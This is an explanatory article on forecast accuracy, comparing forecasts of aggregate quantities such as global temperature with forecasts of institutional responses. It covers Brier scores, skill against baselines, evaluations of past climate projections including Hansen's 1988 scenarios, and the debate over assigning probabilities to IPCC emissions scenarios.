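# Forecasting large-scale quantities and forecasting how institutions will respond

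## The two kinds of forecast and how accuracy is measured

A forecast states in advance what will happen, or how probable it is. Demographers estimate how many people will be alive in 2050, and climate scientists estimate how warm the planet will be. Lawyers, traders and political analysts try to predict what a court, a central bank or a parliament will decide. Many people consider forecasts of quantities dependable and forecasts of decisions little better than guesswork. Testing that belief requires comparing old forecasts with what happened, which is harder than it seems, partly because a single forecast often contains both kinds of claim.

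Suppose a forecaster says that the world in 2100 will be 2.7°C warmer than before industrialisation, and that governments will respond to the warming by leaving their present climate policies roughly as they are. The first claim is about physics, specifically how much a certain path of emissions will raise the average temperature. The second is about what some two hundred governments will choose to do for the rest of the century. The 2.7°C figure comes from *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) by Climate Action Tracker, a group that compares governments' climate promises with their policies, and the report makes only the first claim. Either claim could fail without the other, since the climate could turn out to be more sensitive than the models assume, or governments could change their policies.

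The temperature in this example is an aggregate quantity, meaning a total or average over many parts, as are world population and installed computing power. The governments' actions are institutional responses, meaning what a government, court, company or other organised body decides to do about a development. The distinction is not clean, because some aggregate quantities, such as annual emissions and the temperature in 2100, depend heavily on energy policy.

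### Conditional forecasts and scenarios

Climate Action Tracker deals with the difficulty by making four forecasts, each with its own assumption about governments.

| Assumption about governments | Warming by 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| They continue current policies | 2.7°C | 2.2–3.4°C |
| They meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.1–3.2°C |
| They also meet their binding long-term targets | 2.1°C | 1.7–2.6°C |
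| They carry out everything they have announced, including net-zero targets | 1.9°C | 1.5–2.4°C |

Each row is a conditional forecast, which says what follows if a stated assumption holds. Climate scientists usually call this a projection. The central figure is 0.8°C lower under the bottom row's assumption than under the top row's. The range within the top row is 1.2°C, even though the assumption about governments is fixed. So a forecaster who knew what every government would do would still be unsure of the temperature by more than a degree.

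The assumption itself is a scenario, a description of a possible future with or without a probability. Scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts", according to the glossary in *Annex I* (2023) by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Researchers begin with an emission scenario, which describes future emissions and the population, economy and technology behind them. They use it to derive concentrations of greenhouse gases in the air, then feed those into a climate model, which produces the projection.

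A scenario describes what would happen under certain conditions, though it is easy to read as a prediction. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) describes one from the UN Environment Programme in which warming peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C in the middle of the century and then declines. That outcome would take a very large change in policy, because it requires the world to cut emissions by 45% by 2035, and countries' current pledges would cut them by 11–15% if carried out in full. UNEP does not offer the scenario as the likely result.

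Some forecasters also try to predict policy. Mobir, Movalia and colleagues (2026), in *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2026*, use past evidence to estimate what has driven each country's climate policy and project how that policy will probably evolve. They combine this with uncertain economic growth, population, fuel prices and technology costs to get a range of emissions, then add the uncertainty in the climate system to get a range of temperatures. The resulting probabilities therefore reflect both kinds of forecast. They are still conditional, because the baseline assumes no major acceleration in climate policy or clean-technology innovation.

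The political scientist William Ascher, in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, notes that many environmental forecasts are conditional in this way and that their policy conditions rarely hold exactly. If emissions differed from those in the scenario, the gap between projected and observed temperature combines errors about the climate with errors about what people would do. An evaluator can separate the two by running the old model with the actual emissions and comparing the result with the observed temperature. A planner who relied on the original projection may reasonably care more about the whole gap.

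Ascher also points to models that leave out policy responses. In the early models of the Club of Rome, a group known for its 1970s work on the limits to economic growth, pollution rises and resources run down while nobody reacts. Omitting the response amounts to assuming there will be none. Some economists instead assume that society adjusts at the lowest cost. Ascher doubts this too, because policies change slowly and policymakers have their own personal and institutional interests.

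### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer who covers a warehouse against fire faces ordinary risk. If records of many similar warehouses show a 1 in 500 chance of fire each year, and a fire would cost £5 million, the expected loss is £10,000 a year. The insurer can use that figure to set a premium.

Often nobody can do that sum. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on one or more of the following:

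1. the right model of the system;
2. the probabilities of the model's inputs, and how those inputs depend on one another;
3. the values by which to rank the outcomes.

The insurer has all three: a model of how often warehouses burn, a probability, and money as the common measure of loss. A government planning for 2100 may have none of them. Economists disagree about how technology and growth will shape emissions, there is no agreed probability that a given country will abandon coal, and people disagree about how much today's population should sacrifice for people not yet born. Lempert and colleagues accept that probabilities work well for well-defined problems, but argue that under deep uncertainty decision-makers often do better to look for policies that work reasonably well across many possible futures.

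The IPCC now uses almost the same three-part definition. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) explains that some disciplines define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. The IPCC treats that as a special case of a broader idea of risk that also covers probabilities and consequences that are imprecise, disputed or unknown.

Deep uncertainty corresponds only loosely to institutional responses, and ordinary risk only loosely to aggregate quantities. Lempert and colleagues describe how researchers used temperature records going back to 1856 to derive probabilities for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide. They find such methods less convincing for the social and economic forces behind emissions, which change over time and depend on one another. But uncertainty also varies among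 quantities that no institution decides. The 2024 paper notes that scientists can project global mean temperature far more accurately than extreme rainfall in a particular river basin. Conversely, a court that has ruled on hundreds of similar appeals gives the forecaster a base rate, which is how often the same kind of event has happened in comparable cases. The forecaster then faces something close to ordinary risk, much as an insurer does.

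### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

The simplest measure is percentage error. Suppose a demographer forecast, when the world had 7.0 billion people, that it would have 8.24 billion at a later date. The actual count was 8.0 billion, so the forecast was 0.24 billion too high, an error of 3%.

That figure overstates the demographer's accuracy, because most of those 8 billion people were already alive on the day of the forecast. The demographer expected the population to grow by 1.24 billion and it grew by 1.0 billion, so the error in the growth was 24%. The size of a percentage error depends on what it is a percentage of, and the effect is even larger for temperature. Someone who expects 1.0°C of warming and sees 0.8°C has overestimated the warming by 25%, but has overestimated the planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, by less than 0.1%.

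Careful forecasters also give a range, such as one they expect to contain the outcome 80% of the time. We can test these ranges by counting how often they contain the outcome across many forecasts. If only half the outcomes fall inside the 80% ranges, the forecaster was overconfident. This is the usual fault, and Lempert and colleagues cite the finding that experts routinely underestimate uncertainty. The width of the ranges also matters, because a wide enough range will contain nearly every outcome. The forecasts counted should also be independent of each other. A population forecast that is too high in 2020 will probably be too high in 2021 and 2022 too, so those three misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

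Sometimes the outcome is uncertain. UNEP put greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about 0.16 billion (roughly 0.3%) below 2024, according to Carbon Brief. The figures are provisional, and UNEP would not say whether emissions had really fallen. An evaluator could already score a forecast of the total to within a few percent, but would have to wait to score a forecast that emissions would fall in 2025.

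The main problem with checking forecasts for distant dates is the wait for the outcome, which Ascher considers the biggest obstacle to weeding out poor environmental forecasting methods. He finds a weakness in each substitute for waiting. A model can do well over a few years and then miss a change in the pattern. It can reproduce the past because its builders chose its settings to do so. Several models can agree because their builders share data and outlook.

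### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

Whether a legislature passes a bill by a certain date is a yes-or-no question, so the forecaster gives a probability, and accuracy can't be measured as a percentage error. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

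Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau because forecasters were tailoring their forecasts to the marking scheme. His score removes the incentive. If an event really has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 0.8 can expect an average score of 0.16. Claiming certainty raises the expected score to 0.20, and retreating to 0.5 raises it to 0.25. The honest number does best. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.)

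Calibration, a separate property, is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts.

| Stated probability of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

These forecasts contained information, since it rained more often when the stated probability was higher. But they were badly calibrated, because it rained only half the time when the forecaster was most sure of rain. A user who had seen the table could have corrected for this by reading "90%" as about "50%".

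Good calibration alone does not make a forecast very useful. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Brier observed that the most useful forecasts tend to be near 0 or 100%, if they are right. Meteorologists therefore use separate measures for different qualities of a forecast. *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, an Environment Canada training course by Laurence Wilson, uses the Brier score for accuracy, a different score for skill, and a diagram of stated against observed frequencies for reliability, Wilson's word for calibration.

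Measuring accuracy in these ways requires a number and a clear event. The forecast that governments will come under growing pressure to act on climate change has no deadline, no probability and no test of what counts as pressure, so no outcome could show it to be wrong. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather-forecasting specialists, lists ways to check worded forecasts, but these rely on judging by eye or on sorting outcomes into categories that someone has to define first. A vague forecast cannot receive a Brier score. The problem is worse for institutional responses than for quantities, because a forecast of world population has an obvious unit, while "the government will respond strongly" can mean many different things.

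A single clear forecast does not prove much either. Bills given an 80% chance of passing should still fail one time in five, so only a run of such forecasts can show whether the 80% was sound.

### Comparing accuracy across the two kinds

A 3% error in a population total can't be compared directly with a Brier score of 0.2, because neither can be converted into the other. The first is a percentage of a large number that changes slowly, and the second is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Neither measure shows how hard the forecast was.

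A rough comparison becomes possible with a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that takes no special insight. Skill is the improvement over that rule:

skill = 1 − (forecast's average squared error ÷ baseline's average squared error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. Zero means no better than the simple rule, and a negative number means worse. For yes-or-no events, the average squared error is the Brier score. In an example from Brier's paper, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill of the actual forecasts was about 0.55.

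The same calculation works for the imaginary demographer. A forecast of "no change" would have given 7.0 billion, an error of 1.0 billion. Suppose that continuing the earlier trend would have given 7.7 billion, an error of 0.3 billion. The table shows both comparisons alongside two sets of yes-or-no forecasts with a Brier score of 0.2.

| Forecast | Baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Population, 3% too high | No change | 0.94 |
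| Population, 3% too high | Earlier trend continues | 0.36 |
| Brier score 0.2, events happen half the time | Always say 50% | 0.20 |
| Brier score 0.2, events happen one time in ten | Always say 10% | −1.2 |

The 3% error is very good compared with one simple rule and moderately good compared with another. The Brier score of 0.2 shows a little skill when the events are as likely as not. When they are rare, it is much worse than the 0.09 that someone who knew only the base rate would have scored. Anyone who compares population forecasts with forecasts of court rulings has to say which baseline was used for each, because a weak baseline for one can be enough to make it look better than the other.

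The baseline must also be one that a person could have used at the time. Brier pointed out that a forecaster does not know beforehand how often it will rain and has to estimate this from past weather. In his example, a guess of 20% when the true rate was 30% would have scored 0.44, barely worse than the 0.42 for guessing 30%. When a new kind of body makes a new kind of decision, past cases may be few or poorly matched, so the choice of baseline becomes a matter of judgement.

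Another option is to turn the quantity into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the population will pass 7.9 billion by a given date, and use Brier scores throughout. This puts all the forecasts on one scale, but the difficulty of the question then depends on the threshold. A score close to zero would have been easy to get with a threshold of 5 billion and very hard to get with one of 7.99 billion.

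## Global temperature forecasts since 1970

Climate scientists have been publishing forecasts of global temperature since 1970, so the oldest can now be compared with more than fifty years of observations. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic check of these forecasts in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They looked for papers that gave both a future path of temperature and the future carbon dioxide levels behind it. They found eleven, published between 1970 and 1993, with 14 projections, and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports (1990, 1996 and 2001) to make 17. They left the IPCC's 2007 report out of the main count because ten years of data was too little to judge it.

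The simplest of these models were a few equations balancing incoming sunlight against outgoing heat. The most complex were early versions of today's simulations, which divide the atmosphere into a grid. Hausfather and colleagues compared each projection with five records of observed temperature from NASA, the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, Britain's Hadley Centre with the University of East Anglia, the research group Berkeley Earth, and the researchers Cowtan and Way. They used only the years after each projection was published, up to 2017 or the end of the projection, so no modeller could have adjusted a model to fit those observations.

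### Warming over time and warming per unit of forcing

The first measure is the rate of warming in degrees per decade. Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed rates included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four were too high and three were too low.

The second measure separates errors about the climate from errors about emissions by using radiative forcing, which is the change that some influence makes to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Extra carbon dioxide has a positive forcing because it lets less heat escape to space. Sulphate particles from burning coal have a negative one because they reflect sunlight. Dividing the warming by the forcing shows how strongly the climate responds to a given push:

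implied transient climate response = F₂ₓ × ΔT ÷ ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing over the same period, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the researchers set at 3.7 watts per square metre. The result is roughly how much the world will have warmed by the time carbon dioxide has doubled.

Suppose a model projects 0.30°C of warming per decade from forcing that grows by 0.50 watts per square metre per decade. Its implied response is 3.7 × 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 2.2°C. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade while forcing grows by 0.35, the real response is 2.1°C. The model overestimated the warming by 50%, but almost all of the error came from its assumptions about emissions.

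On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five of these had failed the first test. A projection by the American climatologist J. Murray Mitchell had passed the first test but failed this one. Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection's skill against a baseline forecast of no change. The table shows a selection, including projections by the British meteorologist John Sawyer, the economist William Nordhaus, the climate scientists Rasool and Schneider, and James Hansen's group at NASA.

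| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

These scores use the size of the error rather than its square, so they are harsher than the skill formula given earlier. A projection that overestimates warming by 50% scores about 0.5 here but would score 0.75 under the earlier formula. Correcting for emissions improved the scores of some projections, but the average across the 17 was 0.69 with or without the correction.

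"No change" was a fair baseline in 1970, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades and anyone extending the recent trend would have missed the warming that followed. It was a weak baseline by 2001, because the world had warmed at a fairly steady 0.2°C per decade for about thirty years and extending that trend would also have produced a good forecast. The 1970s projections are therefore much better evidence than later ones that the modellers understood the physics.

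### Hansen's 1988 scenarios

The best-known of these forecasts is also one of the least accurate on the first measure. In June 1988, Hansen told a US Senate committee that the world was already warming and that he could link the warming to the greenhouse effect with high confidence (*Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, 1988). His projections came from *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model*, in which Hansen, Fung and colleagues (1988) ran one model under three scenarios. In scenario A, emissions grew exponentially. In scenario B, which they thought "perhaps the most plausible", forcing grew roughly linearly. In scenario C, drastic cuts held forcing almost constant after 2000.

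RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, compared all three with observations in 2018. In *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018), the economist Ross McKitrick and the atmospheric scientist John Christy, both critics of the forecast, calculated the carbon dioxide levels it implied. The second column below gives those levels in parts per million (ppm), and the rest comes from RealClimate.

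| Scenario | Carbon dioxide in 2017 | Growth in forcing against best estimate | Warming per decade, 1984–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 ppm | Almost double | 0.33°C |
| B | 403 ppm | 20–30% too high | 0.28°C |
| C | 368 ppm | About 40% too low | 0.16°C |
| Observed | 407 ppm | – | 0.19–0.21°C |

The real world fell between scenarios B and C. For the years after publication, Hausfather and colleagues found that scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54% and that its forcing grew 27% faster than their central estimate of the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. By this rough estimate, a little over half of the error came from the assumed gases and the rest from the model. Scenario B passes the second test because the model's share of the error falls within the uncertainty.

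Other estimates of the model's share are similar. Hansen's model had a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) of 4.2°C. RealClimate suggests that 3.6°C would have fitted better, and Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?* puts the figure at 3.4°C. Hansen's value was 17% higher than the first and 24% higher than the second. These percentages are only roughly comparable with 21%, because warming over a few decades does not scale exactly with eventual warming.

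Scenario B got carbon dioxide nearly right but was wrong about methane, nitrous oxide and especially halocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals that includes the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Halocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, and scenario B assumed that their use would keep growing. Hansen's group designed the scenarios in 1983, four years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs to protect the ozone layer. According to RealClimate, the overestimate of CFCs accounts for almost all of scenario B's excess forcing, because its other errors roughly cancelled. The largest error in the inputs was therefore a failure to foresee how governments would respond to ozone depletion, a cause separate from concern about warming.

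How accurate scenario B looks also depends on the years chosen. When RealClimate first evaluated it in 2007, both the scenario and one of the two observed records showed 0.24°C per decade, so the forecast looked almost perfect. Ten more years of data showed that it had overestimated warming. Hausfather (2017), in *How well have climate models projected global warming?*, put the overestimate at about 30% for 1970–2016, but that period includes 18 years before the forecast appeared. The 54% figure covers only the years after it appeared, so it is a better test of the forecast.

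Choosing the wrong scenario distorts the result even more. Climate Audit's *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988* recounts how Patrick Michaels, a climatologist critical of Hansen, compared observations with scenario A alone and told Congress in 1998 that they contradicted the forecast. Emissions had not followed scenario A, so the comparison could not show whether the model was wrong.

### Whether correcting the inputs is fair

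McKitrick and Christy object to the whole procedure. They argue that a climate model has to turn quantities of gas into forcing, so adjusting the forcing afterwards excuses part of the model. They would accept a correction if Hansen had misjudged carbon dioxide, but he didn't. They also point out that the best match came from scenario C, in which greenhouse gases stop rising in 2000. One possible explanation, they say, is that the gases had very little effect on the climate after the 1990s.

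McKitrick and Christy are right that converting gas concentrations into forcing is part of the model. But the concentrations of methane and CFCs are inputs, just like that of carbon dioxide, and they acknowledge that scenario B had too much of both. Nick Stokes, replying in the comments on their article, showed that the combined forcing of the real gases was between B and C, as was the observed temperature. Scenario C probably came close because its forcing was too low and its model too sensitive, and the two errors offset each other. The three warmest years on record, 2023, 2024 and 2025, also count against the suggestion that greenhouse gases stopped mattering after the 1990s.

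If nobody can rerun the old model with the actual emissions, scaling by forcing is a reasonable substitute, provided the evaluator measures the forcing independently of the observed warming. Someone who inferred the "true" forcing from that warming could make any model pass. The correction should apply to successful forecasts as well as failed ones, as it did to Mitchell's. Evaluators should also report the uncorrected score alongside the corrected one, for anyone who relied on the original forecast.

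Hansen's scenarios also show the limits of scaling. The same model should get about the same score under each scenario, but its skill per unit of forcing was 0.81 for A, 0.79 for B and only 0.28 for C. The oceans take decades to warm, so in scenario C the temperature kept rising after the forcing had levelled off, and the simple ratio counts that delayed warming as extra sensitivity. Gavin Schmidt, who wrote the 2020 paper with three others, acknowledges in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the correction does not work well for scenario C.

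### Right for the wrong reasons

Several early forecasts were right partly by luck. Mitchell's model was too sensitive but also underestimated the forcing, so its temperature forecast was almost exactly right. Most of the 1970s models assumed that the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide at once, which ignores the heat going into the oceans and exaggerates the warming. Many also left out every gas except carbon dioxide, which lowers the forecast warming. Sawyer forecast 0.6°C of warming between 1969 and 2000, and the actual warming was between 0.51°C and 0.56°C. Schmidt calls this accuracy "somewhat fortuitous".

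The second measure partly addresses this problem because it exposes cancellations of this kind, and only Mitchell's projection passed the first measure but failed the second. Later models that include the oceans also match observations. When a model did badly, scientists could find out why. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 calculation projected far too little warming because it left out some effects of water vapour and of changes in the upper atmosphere. Schneider identified the faults in 1975, and a new version in 1981 was much more accurate.

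The second test is easier to pass than it sounds because the margins of error are wide. Nobody knows the real forcing precisely, mainly because the cooling effect of airborne particles is hard to measure. The skill of one 1970 projection, by Syukuro Manabe, could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94. "Consistent" here means that the researchers could not detect a difference. The 17 projections are also far from independent, since three come from Hansen's 1988 model and all are compared with much the same period of Earth's history.

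The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr made a different objection in 2008, which he repeated under Schmidt's article. He argued that Hansen's forecast and the successive IPCC forecasts disagree, so they cannot all have been right. He has a point if "right" means predicting the exact temperature. Hausfather's 2017 review found that warming was about 17% too fast in the IPCC's 1990 projection and about 28% too slow in its 1996 projection. But the forecasts made different assumptions about greenhouse gases, and their errors go in both directions, which suggests there was no general tendency to exaggerate. Pielke also agreed that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict energy use and policy, because he doubted that anyone could.

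### Temperatures to 2025 and the dispute over acceleration

Eight more years of data have not changed the overall picture. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO 2026) put 2025 at 1.44°C ± 0.13°C above the 1850–1900 average. According to *State of the climate* (Hausfather 2026), that is almost exactly the average of the 37 models behind the IPCC's 2021 report. The IPCC's own projection gives less weight to models that seem too sensitive, and temperatures from 2023 to 2025 were above its central estimate but generally within its range. *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections portrayed the recently observed warming* found that three generations of models had projected 0.06°C to 0.20°C too little warming over land up to 2020. Single years are harder to forecast than decades. Predictions made at the start of 2023 were notably low, while those for 2025 were close.

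Researchers still disagree about whether warming has sped up. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, could not show this in the raw data at the usual 95% confidence level. They then estimated and subtracted the effects of volcanoes, the sun and El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for a year or so. In the adjusted data, the rate of warming rose in 2013 or 2014, with over 99% confidence in each of five datasets. They are less sure how much it rose. Fitting a straight line with one bend gives a current rate of 0.34–0.42°C per decade, while fitting a smooth curve gives 0.25–0.29°C, and they say the two estimates cannot both be right.

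The climate scientist Nathan Lenssen thinks their methods are generally sound but the adjustment is imperfect. In *How robust is our accelerometer?* (Lenssen 2026), he notes that some natural variation remains in the adjusted data and that the statistical tests ignore this uncertainty. He adds that the models also show some acceleration. Their average warming rate rises from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025, although individual runs vary so much that the ranges for the two periods overlap. A real acceleration of about that size would therefore support the models, but a sustained rate of 0.4°C per decade would be harder to reconcile with them.

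The leading explanation is that the air now holds fewer particles that reflect sunlight, because China has cut its sulphur pollution and international rules have cut the sulphur in ships' fuel. Foster and Rahmstorf consider this likely but not settled. If it is correct, regulators pursuing another goal have again changed the inputs to a temperature forecast, this time in a way that adds warming.

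Many press reports on their paper left out its condition and said that the world would pass 1.5°C by 2030. Foster replied in the comments on Lenssen's article that they had not predicted this, and had only said what would happen if warming continued at the pace of the last decade.

### Sea level and regional forecasts

Forecasts of sea level have a more mixed record. In 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and the actual rise was about 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by more than 1 cm. At the time, scientists knew little about how warm water could destabilise the Antarctic ice from below.

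Newer projections were not always more accurate. *Projected sea-level rise may be underestimated* (2012), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, compared the IPCC's latest estimates at the time with satellite data up to 2011. Sea level was rising by 3.2 mm a year against a projected 2 mm, while temperature followed the projections closely. The 1996 projection works out at about 2.7 mm a year, closer than the estimates that replaced it. The IPCC forecast both of these aggregate quantities, but it understood the processes behind sea level much less well.

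A model can also get the global average temperature right while getting individual regions wrong, because errors in different places can offset each other. A reader's comment under Schmidt's article quotes a 2019 review of climate models that lists errors many of them share, such as making the Amazon too dry and producing a band of rain in the tropical Pacific that does not exist. Regional errors like these matter to someone planning a reservoir in Brazil, even if the global average is right.

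Regional forecasts have had some success, however. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo filtered out natural variability and found that observed sea level was within the projections' 90% range across 96% of the ocean's area. The forecasters missed some local detail, with central estimates too high in some regions and too low in others, but their ranges were wide enough to allow for it.

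### Emissions were the harder part

Hausfather and colleagues also checked how well the modellers had predicted forcing. The predicted forcing fell within the range of uncertainty in about nine of the 17 projections, compared with 14 for the climate's response. Most projections overestimated carbon dioxide, and in some it rose up to twice as fast as it really did. The count of nine is a little unfair, because Hansen's group meant scenarios A and C as outer limits and expected neither to happen. But forcing was off by 27% even in scenario B, which the group considered most plausible, and it grew 55% too fast in the IPCC's 1990 projection.

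Climate modellers forecast well how the climate would respond to a given level of emissions, but they were worse at forecasting the emissions themselves, which depended on human choices. In 2007, Schmidt told a critic that he was much less confident about predicting emissions 50 or 100 years ahead than about predicting the climate that would follow from any particular emissions path. He also wished the IPCC had given likelihoods for its scenarios, an idea other researchers have opposed.

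## The dispute over giving probabilities to future emissions

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely. Researchers have argued about that decision ever since. A forecaster who wants to give probabilities for the temperature in 2100 also needs probabilities for emissions, and emissions were the weaker part of the older forecasts.

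According to the IPCC, modelling teams used six models to produce the scenarios, which they based on four storylines about how the world might develop. In the A1 storyline, globalisation continues, economies grow fast and population growth is low. In A2, regions put their own energy security first and trade barriers slow new technology. B1 and B2 give more weight to social and environmental goals. None of the 40 scenarios included new climate policies, though some assumed other measures such as cuts in sulphur pollution.

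In *Emissions Scenarios* (2000), the IPCC assigned no probabilities to its scenarios because it considered it "virtually impossible" to predict emissions accurately. It reasoned that emissions depend on population, economic growth and technology, which researchers understand poorly. It told users that no scenario was a best guess and advised them to use several, from more than one storyline.

In 2001 the IPCC used the scenarios to project between 1.4°C and 5.8°C of warming from 1990 to 2100. The top of its previous range had been 3.5°C. The IPCC did not say how likely the new upper figure was.

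### Schneider's objection and the reply

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, whose faulty 1971 projection appears in the previous section, objected within months. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that people have to assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Without probabilities, he expected users to pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) repeats his analogy that telling policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth is no use unless they also hear how probable it is. Schneider accepted that experts' probabilities would be subjective, but thought experts would make better estimates than the people using the scenarios.

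Schneider (2003) presented a US Senate committee with warming projections for two of the IPCC's scenarios, one in which the world keeps relying on fossil fuels and one in which it moves quickly to cleaner technology. He combined each scenario with a low, a middle and a high estimate of climate sensitivity (1.1°C, 2.0°C and 6.8°C), for which other researchers had calculated probabilities. In the fossil-fuel scenario, warming passed 3.5°C before 2100 with the middle and high estimates. But he couldn't give an overall probability of passing 3.5°C, because nobody had given probabilities for the two scenarios.

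Two people who agree about how the climate responds to emissions can still disagree about the risk of passing 3.5°C if they give the emissions scenarios different probabilities. Suppose the chance of passing it is 60% in the fossil-fuel scenario and 20% in the cleaner one. Someone who considers the scenarios equally likely gets an overall risk of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%, or 40%. Someone who gives the fossil-fuel scenario a 10% chance gets 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%, or 24%.

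Grübler and Nakicenovic, two members of the team behind the scenarios, replied in July 2001 in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) summarises their argument that social systems are fundamentally different from the systems natural scientists study. More observations can narrow the estimates of climate sensitivity, but they can't show how many coal plants India will run in 2070, because nobody has decided that yet. Grübler and Nakicenovic also thought that giving probabilities in a state of ignorance hides the uncertainty behind "spuriously constructed expert opinion".

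Schneider answered that scientists often have to estimate probabilities for things they can't measure, in nature as well as in society. The IPCC's usual range for climate sensitivity, for example, stopped at 4.5°C, while the estimate he showed the senators gave a 10% chance of more than 6.8°C. Probabilities in the natural sciences were less solid than Grübler and Nakicenovic's contrast implied.

The IPCC also had a practical reason for its decision. As the IPCC (2007) later explained, the lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of giving probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough to pass review.

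### The first probabilistic ranges

Other researchers supplied the missing probabilities almost immediately. The table compares their ranges with the IPCC's for warming between 1990 and 2100. The figures for Reilly and co-authors come from the IPCC, and the rest come from Wigley and Raper's *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001).

| Source | Warming, 1990–2100 | Stated probability |
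|---|---|---|
| IPCC, second assessment | 0.8–3.5°C | None |
| IPCC, third assessment | 1.4–5.8°C | None |
| Reilly and co-authors | 1.1–4.5°C | 90% |
| Wigley and Raper | 1.7–4.9°C | 90% |

Wigley and Raper ran a simple climate model 109,375 times, once for every combination of 35 emissions scenarios, 25 values of climate sensitivity, and five values each for the carbon cycle, the effect of airborne particles and the mixing of heat into the ocean. They spaced the values so that each was equally probable, so the share of runs above a given level of warming was the probability of exceeding it. They put the chance of more than 5.8°C of warming at 0.6%.

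They had no probabilities for the emissions scenarios, so they treated all 35 as equally likely, as Schneider had said users would. With equal weights, the probability of severe warming depends on how many scenarios of each type the modellers wrote. If every team had submitted one more high-emissions scenario, that probability would have risen even though nothing in the world had changed. The choice of weights mattered because uncertainty about emissions widened the range of projected warming about as much as uncertainty about climate sensitivity did.

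Wigley and Raper had doubts about weighting the scenarios equally. Some of the high scenarios implied very high levels of ozone in the lower atmosphere, where it is a pollutant. Wigley and Raper estimated that accounting for efforts to control it could lower the forcing in 2100 by up to 1 watt per square metre in those scenarios.

Their median forecast for 1990 to 2030 was 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the world has warmed at about that rate or slightly faster. This does little to support the equal weights, because a forecast can do well for thirty years with almost any set of weights. Schneider pointed out to the Senate that his two scenarios had similar emissions for several decades and diverged only after 2050.

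### When people act on the forecast

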